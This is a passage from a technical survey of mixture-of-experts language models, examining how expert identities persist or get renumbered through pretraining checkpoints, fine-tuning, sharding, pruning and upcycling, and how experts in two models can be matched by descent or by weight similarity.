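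The closest experiment to the missing control used a smaller model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B while forcing every token of a question or answer through the experts that the original router preferred on average for that passage. They then repeated the fine-tuning with two shuffles of the expert numbers in those preferences, one only within communities (groups of experts that the router tends to select together) and one across the whole layer. They removed the forced routing before testing.

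| Routing during fine-tuning | Mean score, mathematics data | Mean score, coding data |
|---|---|---|
| Forced, correct numbers | 24.08 | 31.54 |
| Forced, shuffled within communities | 18.77 | 24.87 |
| Forced, shuffled across the layer | 3.59 | 17.96 |

The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, and those in the first row come from a single training run. Training with tokens sent to the wrong experts did much more damage than forcing alone, so Moonlight's experts are not interchangeable. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, shuffling across the layer was slightly less harmful than shuffling within communities, so the order of the last two rows isn't general. The Moonlight result makes interchangeability an unlikely explanation for the Chimera, whose parents have more experts that are similarly specialised. However, this evidence comes from a different model, and the intervention took place during training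 rather than at assembly.

Even without the control, the Chimera is strong evidence that R1 and V3-0324 number their experts the same way overall. It is weaker evidence about individual pairs, because a few dozen mismatches among 14,848 would hardly change three benchmark scores or a usage figure.

A router may also work with experts from another version, but less well than with the experts it was trained with. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) swaps routers at evaluation between a model trained to use a fixed eight experts and one trained with an "elastic" scheme. It attributes the full gain from elastic training to the router and experts having adapted to each other. Compatible numbering is therefore only a minimum requirement for swapping routers.

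### How early routing settles

Checkpoints of one run allow a more direct look at how long experts keep their tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues call their measure router saturation. It is the overlap formula from earlier with the final checkpoint as the second version. They ran OLMoE's checkpoints from 1%, 10%, 20% and 40% of pretraining on a sample of web text. At the 1% checkpoint, up to about 60% of the eight selections per token already matched the final model, which is nearly five experts out of eight. At 40% of pretraining the figure was up to about 80%. "Up to" matters here, because the layers differ: later layers settled earlier and layer 0 was much slower than the rest. (Muennighoff and colleagues equate the 1% checkpoint with 20 billion tokens. Out of 5.1 trillion that is nearer to 0.4%, which makes the early agreement more striking.)

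These percentages measure what the argument from descent leaves open, and they also support the argument. A consistent reordering of the experts between the checkpoints would have lowered the overlap to about 12.5%, the level of random routing. Overlap far above that level therefore confirms that most expert numbers still refer to the same experts. Low overlap would be ambiguous, since either reordering or a lot of learning could cause it.

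In *FLAME-MoE*, Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025) applied the same measure to a family of open models with 64 experts per layer. They saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints per model. By the middle of training, more than 70% of expert selections matched those of the final checkpoint in most layers of the largest model, which has 1.7 billion active parameters. Agreement rose sharply within the first few thousand of 11,029 steps, and deeper layers again settled faster.

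Saturation depends on how far a checkpoint is from the final one, so these figures don't establish that FLAME-MoE's routing is more stable than OLMoE's. The whole FLAME-MoE run used 23 billion tokens, roughly what OLMoE had seen at its first measured checkpoint, so all of FLAME-MoE's checkpoints are close to its final one. If OLMoE's checkpoint at 40 billion tokens were treated as final, its saturation at 20 billion would presumably be much higher than 60%.

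The two studies reached different results for the single highest-scoring expert. In OLMoE it settled more slowly than the set of eight, whereas Kang and colleagues found higher agreement for smaller $k$. The top expert can be more stable than the larger set if it scores well above the rest while the lower-ranked experts change. It can be less stable if several high-scoring experts change order within a stable set. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* seems to show the second pattern. Between its two training variants, the top expert differed for 13.62% of tokens, but only 7.08% of the top-eight set differed, or 0.57 experts per token. Agreement this high would be hard to explain unless both variants started from the same weights.

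Agreement is higher still between neighbouring checkpoints. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, recorded the top expert for each of 16,384 tokens and measured the share of tokens that had the same top expert at the next checkpoint, 200 steps later. For models with 80 million active parameters and 64 experts, this share was at chance level at step 200, about 60% at step 400 and above 95% at the end of training.

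Even if 95% of tokens keep their expert over each interval, losses can add up. If a different random 5% of tokens moved away in each interval and none returned, only about 60% would still have their original expert after ten intervals. If the same borderline tokens kept switching back and forth, the figure would stay close to 95%. Telling these cases apart requires comparing distant checkpoints. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of saved checkpoints. With ordinary routing, where each token picks its experts, assignments were very consistent over short gaps but less so over the longest ones, so some of the movement does accumulate.

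An expert's function may still change after routing settles. Jha and colleagues measured how much the loss rose when they disabled one expert at a time in trained models. Training on data repeated 32 times instead of unrepeated data multiplied this increase by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128, although routing settled early in all of them. An expert can receive nearly the same tokens from early in training and still become more or less important to the model, depending on what it learns from them.

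### How much routing survives post-training

Fine-tuning changes the data and often the objective, so there is less reason to expect tokens to stay with their experts. Lee and colleagues tested this on Moonlight, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code for five epochs (782 steps) and compared its routing with the base model's on about 5,000 held-out tokens per domain.

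They measured retention at three levels. The broadest is each expert's share of tokens, and a narrower one is the overlap between the sets of selected experts. The third is which experts are selected together. To measure this, they built a network for each layer, with experts as nodes and links weighted by how often the same token is routed to both experts. They kept the heaviest 10% of the links and used an algorithm to divide the experts into communities. They then compared the communities before and after training using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 when the communities are identical.

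The comparison covered ordinary fine-tuning and three alternatives. The first restores the load-balancing loss used in pretraining. The second, the paper's own method, is Router Prior Bias, which nudges the router's scores during training towards the experts that the base router tends to select. The third penalises any change in the router's weights.

| Training method | Overlap, maths | Overlap, coding | Community NMI, maths | Community NMI, coding |
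|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.575 | 0.588 |
| With load-balancing loss | 0.420 | 0.391 | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| Router Prior Bias | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Penalty on router changes | 0.480 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.632 |

In every case, an average of between 2.3 and 2.9 of a token's six experts stayed the same. That is a large change for a short fine-tune, and it makes carrying labels over from a base model risky. But the share that stayed the same is still four to five times the chance level of 9.4%, which rules out a wholesale renumbering of the experts. Renumbering was a real possibility because Lee and colleagues split the experts eight ways across devices for training and evaluated the model in different software.

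The penalty on router changes did not preserve noticeably more overlap than Router Prior Bias. This suggests that much of the rerouting comes through the hidden states, the second term in the formula for score changes, though a stronger penalty might have preserved more overlap.

Shares of tokens did not distinguish the four methods. Half the summed difference in shares was between 0.31 and 0.33 for all of them, so roughly a third of the routing load moved to other experts. The community scores separate the methods better, but most of the apparent agreement reflects which experts are popular. Lee and colleagues generated random networks in which each expert kept its popularity but had no preferred partners, and the real networks' NMI was only 0.04 to 0.09 higher. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routing is close to uniform, the score was about 0.49 whatever the training method.

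Retained routing is also a weak indicator of how well a model performs. On mathematics, Router Prior Bias scored 45.77 in its own domain against 29.44 for ordinary fine-tuning, though its overlap was only 0.016 higher. In the experiment with shuffled numbers, the models with numbers shuffled across the layer performed worst but had the highest community NMI, 0.642 for mathematics and 0.650 for coding. Sometimes retained routing and better performance do occur together, as with the method of He and colleagues, which largely preserves the base routing. After training on general instructions without any mathematics, a model tuned with this method kept more of the base model's mathematical ability than an ordinary fine-tune did.

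How much of its role an expert keeps during fine-tuning may depend on how the base model learned to route. *AME-TS* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model for forecasting time series. During fine-tuning on the M5 dataset, a standard mixture's routing agreement with its initial checkpoint fell from about 0.73 to about 0.40. The proposed model, which is pretrained to tie experts to recognisable regimes in the data, largely kept its routing even when fine-tuned without that guidance. Whether language models would benefit in the same way is an open question.

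### Two experts that exchange roles

Partial overlap does not rule out the troublesome possibility that two experts gradually take over each other's work, so that the expert at position 1 does what the expert at position 2 used to do. A small example shows how this could happen without anything moving between positions.

Take two experts, a router that selects one of them, and the tokens $p = (2, 1)$ and $q = (1, 2)$. The router rows start at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and training slowly swings them half a turn around their midpoint:

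| Stage | Row at position 1 | Row at position 2 | $p$ goes to | $q$ goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| End | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the networks swap in the same way, so that position 1 always outputs $(10, 0)$ at the start and $(0, 10)$ at the end, and position 2 does the reverse. The finished layer then gives both tokens the same outputs as the original layer. Matching by descent pairs 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, because each position's final weights developed from its original ones. Matching by resemblance pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 1, because those experts have the same router rows, tokens and outputs.

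The change over the whole run would be easy to miss when comparing only neighbouring checkpoints. If the run saved a checkpoint every ten degrees, there would be 18 intervals, and each token would change position in only one of them ($q$ between 10 and 20 degrees, $p$ between 160 and 170). Agreement between neighbours would average 94%, even though agreement between the first and last checkpoints would be zero.

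Both matches are valid, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the comparison. Matching by descent is right for studying what training did to a particular set of weights. Transplanting experts behind another version's router, as in the Chimera, requires matching by resemblance, because matching by number would send $p$ to the wrong network. A label such as "geographic terms" should also be transferred by resemblance.

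A complete exchange is probably rare. Halfway through the example, the two tokens each receive the output $(10, 10)$, which is wrong for both, and it isn't obvious why training that reduces the loss would pass through such a state. The high saturation of OLMoE's later checkpoints also rules out exchanges on a large scale, but a few could still occur. Under balanced routing, two of 64 experts account for about 3% of a layer's selections, so even a complete swap between them would barely lower the average saturation.

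Partial exchanges seem more plausible, especially between experts with similar functions. In layer 7 of OLMoE, experts 23 and 48 both specialise in connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore", and Muennighoff and colleagues report a co-activation of 60% between them. Such a pair could exchange much of their function while the set of selected experts stayed the same. Detecting this requires checking where each expert's old tokens go in the new version and examining the experts' outputs.

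### Operations that change the numbers

Premise 4 still holds when experts exchange roles, but software can break it in several ways, and the result depends on the operation. The table shows the results for expert 43 in a layer of 64 experts, numbered from 0.

| Operation | Example | Where expert 43 ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Script sorts expert names as text | Position 38 |
| Sharding | Eight devices hold eight consecutive experts each | Device 5, local number 3 |
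| Pruning | Experts 3 and 27 deleted, gaps closed | Position 41 |
| Duplication | Server keeps two copies of a busy expert | Two physical slots |

The script in the conversion example makes the common mistake of sorting numbers as text, which puts "10" before "2". The order therefore begins 0, 1, 10, 11, and only experts 0 and 1 keep their positions. The model breaks if the script stacks the expert networks in this order but leaves the router unchanged. If it also sorts the router rows this way, the model still works, so nobody has a reason to check the order.

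Sharding spreads a layer's experts over several devices, and each device may number its own share from 0. If each device holds a consecutive block of eight experts, the original number is eight times the device number plus the local number, so local expert 3 on device 5 is expert 43. If the system instead assigns experts to eight devices in turn, the same device and local number refer to expert 29. A program that reassembles the shards must use the right formula for the layout.

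Pruning deletes experts that seem dispensable. If someone deletes expert 0 and renumbers the rest, every remaining expert's number drops by one. Comparing routes by number would then make the pruned model appear to route almost at random, even though the remaining experts' networks are unchanged. In models with group-limited routing, renumbering can also change the routing itself. If someone removes eight of the 32 experts in DeepSeek-V3's first group and divides the remaining 248 into eight groups of 31, the first group will contain its 24 remaining experts plus seven from the second group. The router may then choose different groups even for tokens that never used a deleted expert.

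Duplicating an expert makes the relation one-to-many. Serving systems duplicate experts that receive far more traffic than others, so that a copy on another device can take half the load. DeepSeek's open-source expert-parallel load balancer uses estimated loads to select which experts to duplicate and to assign the copies to devices. It returns a map between the logical experts, which the router scores, and the physical slots that hold their copies.

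A server with six slots for four experts might fill them with experts 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1, in that order. A log that records slots 0 and 3 as separate experts then splits expert 2's traffic between them. Another server might arrange the same model differently, and the same server might rearrange it when the load changes. Routing logs from such a system should therefore record the experts' logical numbers or include the map from slots to experts in use at the time.

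### Restoring the match

A stored index map reverses the renumbering caused by any of these operations. It lists, for each new position, the old number of the expert now there. A duplicated expert appears twice in the list, and a deleted one does not appear. Researchers can chain maps from successive operations. For example, expert 43 is at position 38 in the file sorted as text, and it moves to 37 if someone then prunes positions 5 and 40. The pruning map sends 37 back to 38, and the conversion map sends 38 back to 43. With these maps, researchers can translate the new model's selections into old numbers before they compute any overlap.

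Without a map, the weights alone may be enough to match experts. Renumbering moves an expert's matrices without changing them, so every surviving expert has an exact copy in the old file. A program can hash each expert's down matrix and look for equal hashes in the same layer. Trained experts practically never have identical matrices by accident, so a matching hash identifies the expert unless the model contains deliberate copies. Those copies share a hash and are interchangeable until further training makes them differ.

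The comparison needs both files in the same form. Some formats transpose matrices or join the gate and up matrices into one, which changes the fingerprint but not the values. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, changes the values too. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) compares expert selections in 16-bit and quantised copies of the same models and replays the quantised model's selections in the 16-bit one. Both steps require each expert to have the same number in both copies. If the numbering were in doubt, one could quantise the original in exactly the same way and compare fingerprints, or look for the closest weights instead of identical ones.

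Fine-tuning a model after its experts have been renumbered usually destroys exact equality, but some weights may still match. If the experts were frozen during fine-tuning, their fingerprints still match. If the router was frozen, its rows are unchanged and identify the experts even if the experts' own weights have changed. Frozen routers are common because the fine-tuning library Unsloth, as Lee and colleagues note, disables router training.

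## Experts copied from one dense model

Experts in checkpoints and fine-tunes could be matched by descent because the earlier version already had numbered experts. An upcycled mixture starts from a dense model, which has no experts, so two mixtures made from the same dense model can be clearly related even if no expert in one has a particular counterpart in the other.

### From one network to 32 equal experts

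Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the method for language models of the T5 family and for image models. For a language model it works like this:

1. Take a trained dense model and choose the layers to convert. Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted every other layer, starting with the second.
2. Copy the feed-forward network of each chosen layer into 32 expert positions.
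3. Copy everything else unchanged, including attention, embeddings and the remaining feed-forward layers.
4. Give each converted layer a router with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02.
5. Continue training with the settings of the dense model.

Copying experts from a dense model, known as upcycling, saves computation. To catch up with the upcycled model, a mixture-of-experts language model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the computation originally used to train the dense model.

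After step 4, all experts in a layer compute the same function $E$, so the layer's output is:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, E(h) = E(h) \sum_{i \in T} w_i$$

If the selected experts' gate weights add up to one, the new layer initially computes exactly what the dense layer did, whichever experts the router selects. Komatsuzaki and colleagues normalised the weights this way for image models but not for language models, where normalising slightly lowered the scores after fine-tuning. Without normalisation, the new layer's output is smaller at first. With 32 equal gate weights, for example, two selected experts would together contribute only a sixteenth of the dense layer's output.

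Two freshly upcycled layers with 32 experts each allow 32! one-to-one pairings, about $3 \times 10^{35}$, and all of them are equally good.

### How the copies come apart

The copies start to differ because the router sends them different tokens. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that token $t$ sends back to the layer's output, and let $J(h_t)$ hold the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the first step, expert $i$ receives the gradient

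$$\sum_{t \,:\, i \in T(t)} w_i(t) \, J(h_t)^{\top} g_t$$

All copies have the same $J$, so their updates can differ only through the tokens they receive and the gate weights.

The router learns very little in this step. When the gate weights add up to one, changing them doesn't change $y$, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient, and only a load-balancing loss can move it. The random router rows therefore determine the first division of tokens among the experts. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) draws router weights with a variance of $2/(5d)$, where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$. If those entries have a typical size of one, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.63, so for most tokens some experts score clearly higher than others.

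In *Marco-MoE*, which describes a family of multilingual models from Alibaba, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that identical copies provide no variance in the gradients at the start and so struggle to specialise. The formula shows that their claim is too strong for a random router, but it fits the kind they use, whose weights all start at zero. Every expert then scores zero on every token at first, and the tie-breaking rule chooses between them. If that rule prefers low numbers, experts 0 to 7 receive the whole first batch with equal gate weights, and eight identical copies would get identical updates. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by making the experts differ before training begins.

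Komatsuzaki and colleagues added random noise to the copied weights to encourage diversity. Small amounts had little or no effect and large amounts hurt performance, which suggests that such help is unnecessary when the router is random.

Since the copies start out identical, the router rows alone determine which copy takes which role. If someone repeats an upcycling run with the same data in the same order, but swaps router rows 3 and 5 before the first step, every token that went to expert 3 now goes to expert 5, and vice versa. The two experts therefore swap updates at every step. Apart from ties and rounding errors, the finished models differ only in that experts 3 and 5 have changed places. In a run from scratch, the same result would require swapping the experts' random initial weights too.

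### Two mixtures from one ancestor

Suppose two laboratories upcycle the same dense model by plain copying but draw different random values for the router rows. Their mixtures share two things that separately trained models lack.

Hidden unit 17 of every expert in both models began as hidden unit 17 of the dense layer, so two experts can be compared entry by entry without first finding a neuron permutation. The trunks also share a coordinate system, because both models inherited their embeddings and attention from the dense model. Further training may move both trunks a little, but there is no arbitrary rotation to undo.

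The two models don't assign the same roles to the same expert numbers. When each router selects two of 32 experts, the models' selections for a token initially overlap by number in 6.25% of cases, which is chance level. Of the freedoms that complicate matching between separate runs, only the expert permutation therefore remains, and starting from the same dense model doesn't help resolve it.

If the two laboratories also use the same router seed, their models start with the same weights, including the router's. The argument from descent then applies to the expert numbers, as it does for two fine-tunes of a common base. Expert 3 starts with the same weights in both models and receives the same kind of token. If the laboratories also used the same data in the same order, the two runs would be identical apart from rounding.

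It is unclear how long the initial division of tokens would last if the runs used different data. Early routing changed quickly in the small models that Jha and colleagues trained from scratch, but an upcycled model starts with a trained trunk, so its hidden states should be steadier. One could test this by upcycling a model several times on different data, with the same router seed in some runs and different seeds in others, and comparing how much experts with the same number overlap at the end.

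### Subtracting the ancestor

Shared ancestry also makes ordinary similarity scores misleading. One such score is the cosine between two experts, with all the weights of each expert written as one long vector. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Let $W$ be the dense ancestor's network and let two experts be $W + D_1$ and $W + D_2$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the changes from further training. Suppose that both changes are at right angles to $W$ and one fifth as long. If $W$ has length 1 and the cosine between the changes is $c$, then:

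$$\cos(W + D_1, \, W + D_2) = \frac{1 + 0.04\,c}{1.04}$$

| How the two changes are related | Cosine of the full weights | Cosine after subtracting $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ($c = 0$) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Partly alike ($c = 0.5$) | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Identical ($c = 1$) | 1.00 | 1 |

Two experts copied from the same dense model still have a cosine of 0.96 even if they learned nothing in common after the copy. Unrelated experts trained from scratch have a cosine near 0, because two random matrices with three million entries each have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. Raw cosines therefore can't be compared between the two kinds of model.

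In this example, the full weights and the subtracted weights rank the pairs in the same order. The rankings can disagree when some experts have changed more than others. Suppose expert A has moved by 0.2, and its candidate partners in the other model are B and C. B has moved by 0.4 in a partly similar direction ($c = 0.5$). C has received few tokens and moved by only 0.05, in an unrelated direction. With the full weights, the cosine is 0.95 between A and B and 0.98 between A and C, so a program would match A with C. After subtracting $W$, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, so it would match A with B.

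Subtracting $W$ can leave other parts that the experts share. Further training may move all the copies in the same direction, for example because the new data differ from the old. If this shared movement accounts for half the squared length of every change, pairs score at least 0.5 on average, whether or not the experts match. Weight decay has a similar effect. If it shrinks the inherited weights by 10%, subtracting $W$ leaves $-0.1W$ in every expert. Two experts whose other changes are unrelated and 0.2 times as long as $W$ then have a cosine of 0.2.

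Subtracting each layer's average expert instead removes all these shared parts at once and doesn't require the dense model's file. The separation is less exact with only a few experts, because the average then contains a noticeable part of each expert's own change.

### Partial reinitialisation

Several later methods give the copies different starting weights, and some of them make the experts much easier to match as a side effect. Drop-Upcycling (Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) removes some of the weights the copies share. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the method picks hidden units of the dense network at random and replaces their weights with draws from a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance as the discarded weights.

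Suppose a random half of the units is replaced independently in each expert. A given unit then has a one-quarter chance of remaining in both of any two experts. If the replacements average about zero, any two experts start with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 rather than 1, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the ancestor's network.

For two models made this way, only the units kept in both experts have a common origin. If unit 17 was replaced in both, the two new units are unrelated, and comparing them would require a neuron permutation. If both projects used the same random seed to choose which units to replace, expert 3 would lack the same inherited units in both models, and this pattern would identify it regardless of the routers. If the seeds differed, two experts might look slightly more alike than others only because they happened to keep more of the same units.

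Erasing half of each expert means the model needs a lot of training to recover. In *FineRMoE*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen2.5-7B by several methods and trained each result on 50 billion tokens. The Drop-Upcycling model averaged 25.9 over ten benchmarks, while a model with 32 plain copies averaged 69.9. Liao, Wang and colleagues note that Drop-Upcycling's developers trained for 500 billion tokens. Jiang and colleagues trained their models for about five trillion.

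### Slices of the dense network

Recent mixtures tend to have many small experts. One way to make them is to cut the dense network into slices, each with a share of the hidden units. The slices' outputs add up to the output of the dense network. The slices contain different units, so they differ from the start, and every expert can be traced to particular units in the dense network.

Liao and colleagues give a formula for which slice each expert comes from. For an ordinary mixture made from $G$ slices, with experts numbered from 0, it reduces to:

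$$\text{slice of expert } k = k \bmod G$$

Suppose a model has 64 experts made from eight slices, with eight copies of each. Expert 43 comes from slice 3, as do experts 3, 11, 19, 27, 35, 51 and 59. Experts in two models built this way can be matched by the slice they came from, which reduces the number of possible pairings from 64! to $(8!)^8$, or about $7 \times 10^{36}$. Descent doesn't determine how to pair the eight copies of a slice in one model with the eight copies in the other.

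If there is only one copy of each slice, the match is unambiguous, because expert $k$ in both models comes from the same hidden units even if the routers had different seeds. But each token then passes through only part of the original network. Liao and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-7B into 16 slices and used four for each token. After further training, the model averaged only 35.8, compared with 68.9 for the dense original. They suspect that the model needed a shared expert.

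The Marco models show what happens when two mixtures slice the same ancestor differently. Jiang and colleagues made both Marco-Nano and Marco-Mini from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, whose feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden units. Nano's experts have 384 units, which makes eight slices, and Mini's have 768, which makes four. If the slices are consecutive blocks, the first slice of Mini covers the first two slices of Nano. A Mini expert therefore has two families of relatives in Nano, and a one-to-one match would hide this. (Jiang and colleagues also apply Drop-Upcycling, so each expert keeps only some of its inherited units.)

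Subtracting the ancestor here requires accounting for scaling. The gate weights of eight slices average one eighth, so the mixture's output would be too small if the slices were left unscaled. Jiang and colleagues compensate by multiplying each of an expert's three matrices by the cube root of the number of slices, which is 2 for Nano. The ancestor of a Nano expert is therefore twice the original slice. Subtracting the unscaled slice would leave a whole copy of it in every expert. What remained of two experts from the same slice would then have a cosine of 0.86, even if each had changed by a fifth of its starting length in unrelated directions.

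Because of SiLU, this scaling only approximates the dense output. A hidden unit with a gate value of 1 contributes about 20% too much.

Liao and colleagues also divide the output, so each expert writes to only half the entries of the layer's output vector. In their main configuration, with 128 experts and 32 slices, experts 11, 43, 75 and 107 start with the same gate and up matrices. Experts 11 and 43 also share a down matrix, while 75 and 107 share a different one that writes to the other half. Two experts can therefore detect the same things in a token but never write to the same entries.

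Of the designs Liao and colleagues compared, the sliced design had the lowest average similarity between experts in a layer, which they take as evidence of specialisation. But the designs already differ before training, because experts in the unsliced mixtures start as whole copies, while most pairs of sliced experts start with different hidden units. Measuring similarity at the first training step would show how much of the difference came from training.

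### Virtual groups

When a mixture contains several copies of each slice, a random router will often select two copies of one slice and none of another. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes an initialisation that prevents this. In the smallest example, it cuts the dense network into two halves and makes two experts from each half, and the router selects two of the four experts. The initialisation groups the experts into two sets, each with one expert from each half, and gives both experts in a set the same router row.

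Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold the two halves with router row $a$, and positions 3 and 4 hold the second set with router row $b$. If a token scores 2 on $a$ and 1 on $b$, the four scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The router selects positions 1 and 2, so the token passes through both halves with equal gate weights, and their weighted outputs add up to a multiple of the dense output. The softmax in this design runs over all four scores, so the two selected positions each have a gate weight of 0.37.

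The weights therefore need rescaling here as well. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that the choice of scaling strongly affected accuracy. Splitting the scaling factor across both layers of an expert worked better than applying all of it to the second.

Matching can use the fact that the two halves of a set receive the same tokens at first. If training gives the set a role, both halves should begin to learn it. So if the first half of set $a$ in one such model best matches the first half of set $b$ in another, the second halves should match too, and if they don't, at least one of the matches is doubtful. With eight slices and eight sets, matching whole sets would leave only 8!, or 40,320, pairings. This works only as long as the halves of each set stay together, and training can move their two router rows apart.

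### Random samples of neurons

One can also draw each expert's hidden units at random instead of cutting the network into consecutive slices. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a ByteDance video model with 128 routed experts per layer, each starting with 1,024 of the 14,336 hidden units in a dense model. On average, two experts share about 73 units, and each dense unit appears in about nine experts. Only about one unit in the whole layer is expected to appear in none.

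The program that draws the units uses the expert's number $i$ as its random seed. If the same code upcycled the same ancestor again, expert $i$ would start with the same 1,024 units, even if the new router had nothing in common with the old one. The index alone would then support a match by descent. With other seeds, matching by descent could at best pair experts that happen to share slightly more than 73 units, and this chance overlap would not indicate the experts' roles.

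Comparing two of these experts entry by entry would miss even the units they share, because a unit may be at position 5 in one expert and position 800 in the other. One first has to trace each unit back to its place in the dense network, by using the recorded seed or finding the dense unit with the closest weights.

The inherited units seem to help the model only modestly. With everything initialised at random, the model scored 70.79 on GenEval, a test of how well generated images match their prompts. Copying only the attention weights raised the score to 81.81, and also sampling the experts' units from the dense model raised it to 83.26. Reinitialising half of the sampled weights, as in Drop-Upcycling, lowered it to 82.66. Each expert inherits only about 7% of the dense layer, so the samples already differ a lot, and erasing half of their weights mostly loses knowledge. The scores don't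 measure whether the trained experts are still recognisable as their original samples.

### Specialists as experts

Some mixtures start with experts that already have different skills. Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trains several copies of a dense model separately on different kinds of data, such as code or mathematics, then uses the feed-forward networks of these specialists as the experts of a mixture. *Symphony-MoE* (Wang, Peng and Yu, 2025) uses as a baseline a version in which the remaining layers are a plain average of the specialists' layers. A related method, BAM, also keeps some of each specialist's attention weights.

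Each expert then comes from a named model. If two mixtures contain the same specialists, their experts can be matched by reading the build scripts, even if the scripts list the models in different orders. If two laboratories train their own code specialists from the same base model, the two code experts share only that base. Their common label suggests that they are alike, which can be tested by subtracting the base weights from each expert. If they are alike, what remains of one laboratory's code expert should resemble what remains of the other's code expert more than what remains of the other's mathematics expert.

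An expert's name describes where it came from and may not describe what it does later. The new router doesn't use the names, and joint training determines which expert processes code. Load balancing can even make it impossible to give each subject its own expert. In a mixture with four experts, one expert per token and equal loads, each expert processes a quarter of the tokens. If half the training data is code, at least half of the code has to go to experts other than the one named for code.

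### Ancestors trained apart

Wang, Peng and Yu wanted to combine experts that did not all descend from the same dense model. They fine-tuned four specialists, with sizes of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The general and mathematics specialists came from Qwen2.5-Base, the code specialist from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the science specialist from the older Qwen2-Base. If two dense models come from separate training runs, hidden unit 17 in one does not correspond to hidden unit 17 in the other.

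The method first merges the layers outside the experts. It averages the embeddings of tokens that the models share and combines the attention weights by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line and so better preserves their length. Then it reorders the hidden units of each specialist to match those of the general one, called the anchor:

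1. Run the same 10.4 million tokens of text through both models.
2. For each layer, record the activation of every hidden unit on every token. Call the resulting tables $A_1$ for the anchor and $A_i$ for the other specialist, with one column per unit.
3. Find the reordering $P$ of the columns that brings the tables closest together, using a standard algorithm for such pairings:

$$\min_P \; \lVert A_1 - A_i P \rVert^2$$

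4. Reorder the gate, up and down matrices of the specialist accordingly.

Finally, Wang, Peng and Yu added a random router that selects two of the four experts, and trained the whole mixture on five billion tokens for six epochs. The version with 1.5-billion-parameter specialists averaged 44.07 on five benchmarks, compared with 40.95 for the best specialist alone. They then removed or changed one component at a time. The last column gives the score on MedCQA, a medical test outside the training domains.

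| Version | Average of five benchmarks | MedCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.07 | 35.26 |
| Only 80% of neurons aligned | 43.57 | 34.61 |
| Plain averaging of embeddings | 40.19 | 31.95 |
| Alignment text from the general domain only | 39.70 | 29.44 |
| Plain averaging of attention | 37.28 | 31.77 |
| No neuron alignment | 33.94 | 26.92 |

Wang, Peng and Yu's conclusion that neuron alignment is essential is hard to reconcile with the algebra. Step 4 permutes an expert's neurons, which leaves its output unchanged for every input. The method never averages the experts' weights, so the mixture computes the same function with or without the alignment. Training shouldn't make a difference either, because an optimiser such as AdamW updates a hidden unit the same way whatever its position.

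The drop attributed to missing alignment may instead come from how the other layers were merged. The scores without alignment are identical to those of the Branch-Train-MiX baseline, 33.94 and 26.92, and that baseline also merges the other layers by plain averaging. In the table, plain averaging lowers the score by 6.79 points for attention and 3.88 for embeddings. If the two losses roughly add up, they total 10.67 points, slightly more than the 10.13 attributed to missing alignment, and could account for the whole difference on the five benchmarks. On MedCQA, they would account for 6.80 of the 8.34 points.

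A further experiment supports this reading. All four specialists came from the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, so they already shared their neuron order and alignment had little to correct. The full method still beat the Branch-Train-MiX baseline by about nine points (45.2 against 36.0). These figures are means of the five printed scores, because the printed average of 47.18 doesn't match those scores.

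Alignment also can't give the experts a common trunk. It reorders the units inside an expert but leaves the expert's inputs and outputs in the coordinates of its original model. If Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 arrange their trunks differently, the science expert has to adapt to the merged trunk during joint training.

Neuron alignment puts the hidden units of two experts in a common order, so their weights can be compared or averaged. Experts copied from one dense network already inherit a common order from it. One could test the effect of alignment on Symphony-MoE directly by building the mixture with the full method, shuffling the hidden units within each expert before the joint training, and seeing whether the final score changes.

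## Measuring how alike two experts are

Aligning the hidden units of two experts makes their weights comparable entry by entry, but aligning every possible pair is slow and doesn't determine which pairs are similar. Matching experts by similarity starts with scoring each pair. A good score stays the same under changes that don't affect the model's behaviour, but changes when an expert's function changes. None of the common scores meets both requirements in every case.

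Three small experts show where they fail. Each has two hidden units with ReLU and no biases.

| Expert | Input rows | Output columns | Output for $h = (2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Crossed | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Rescaled | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (2, 1) |

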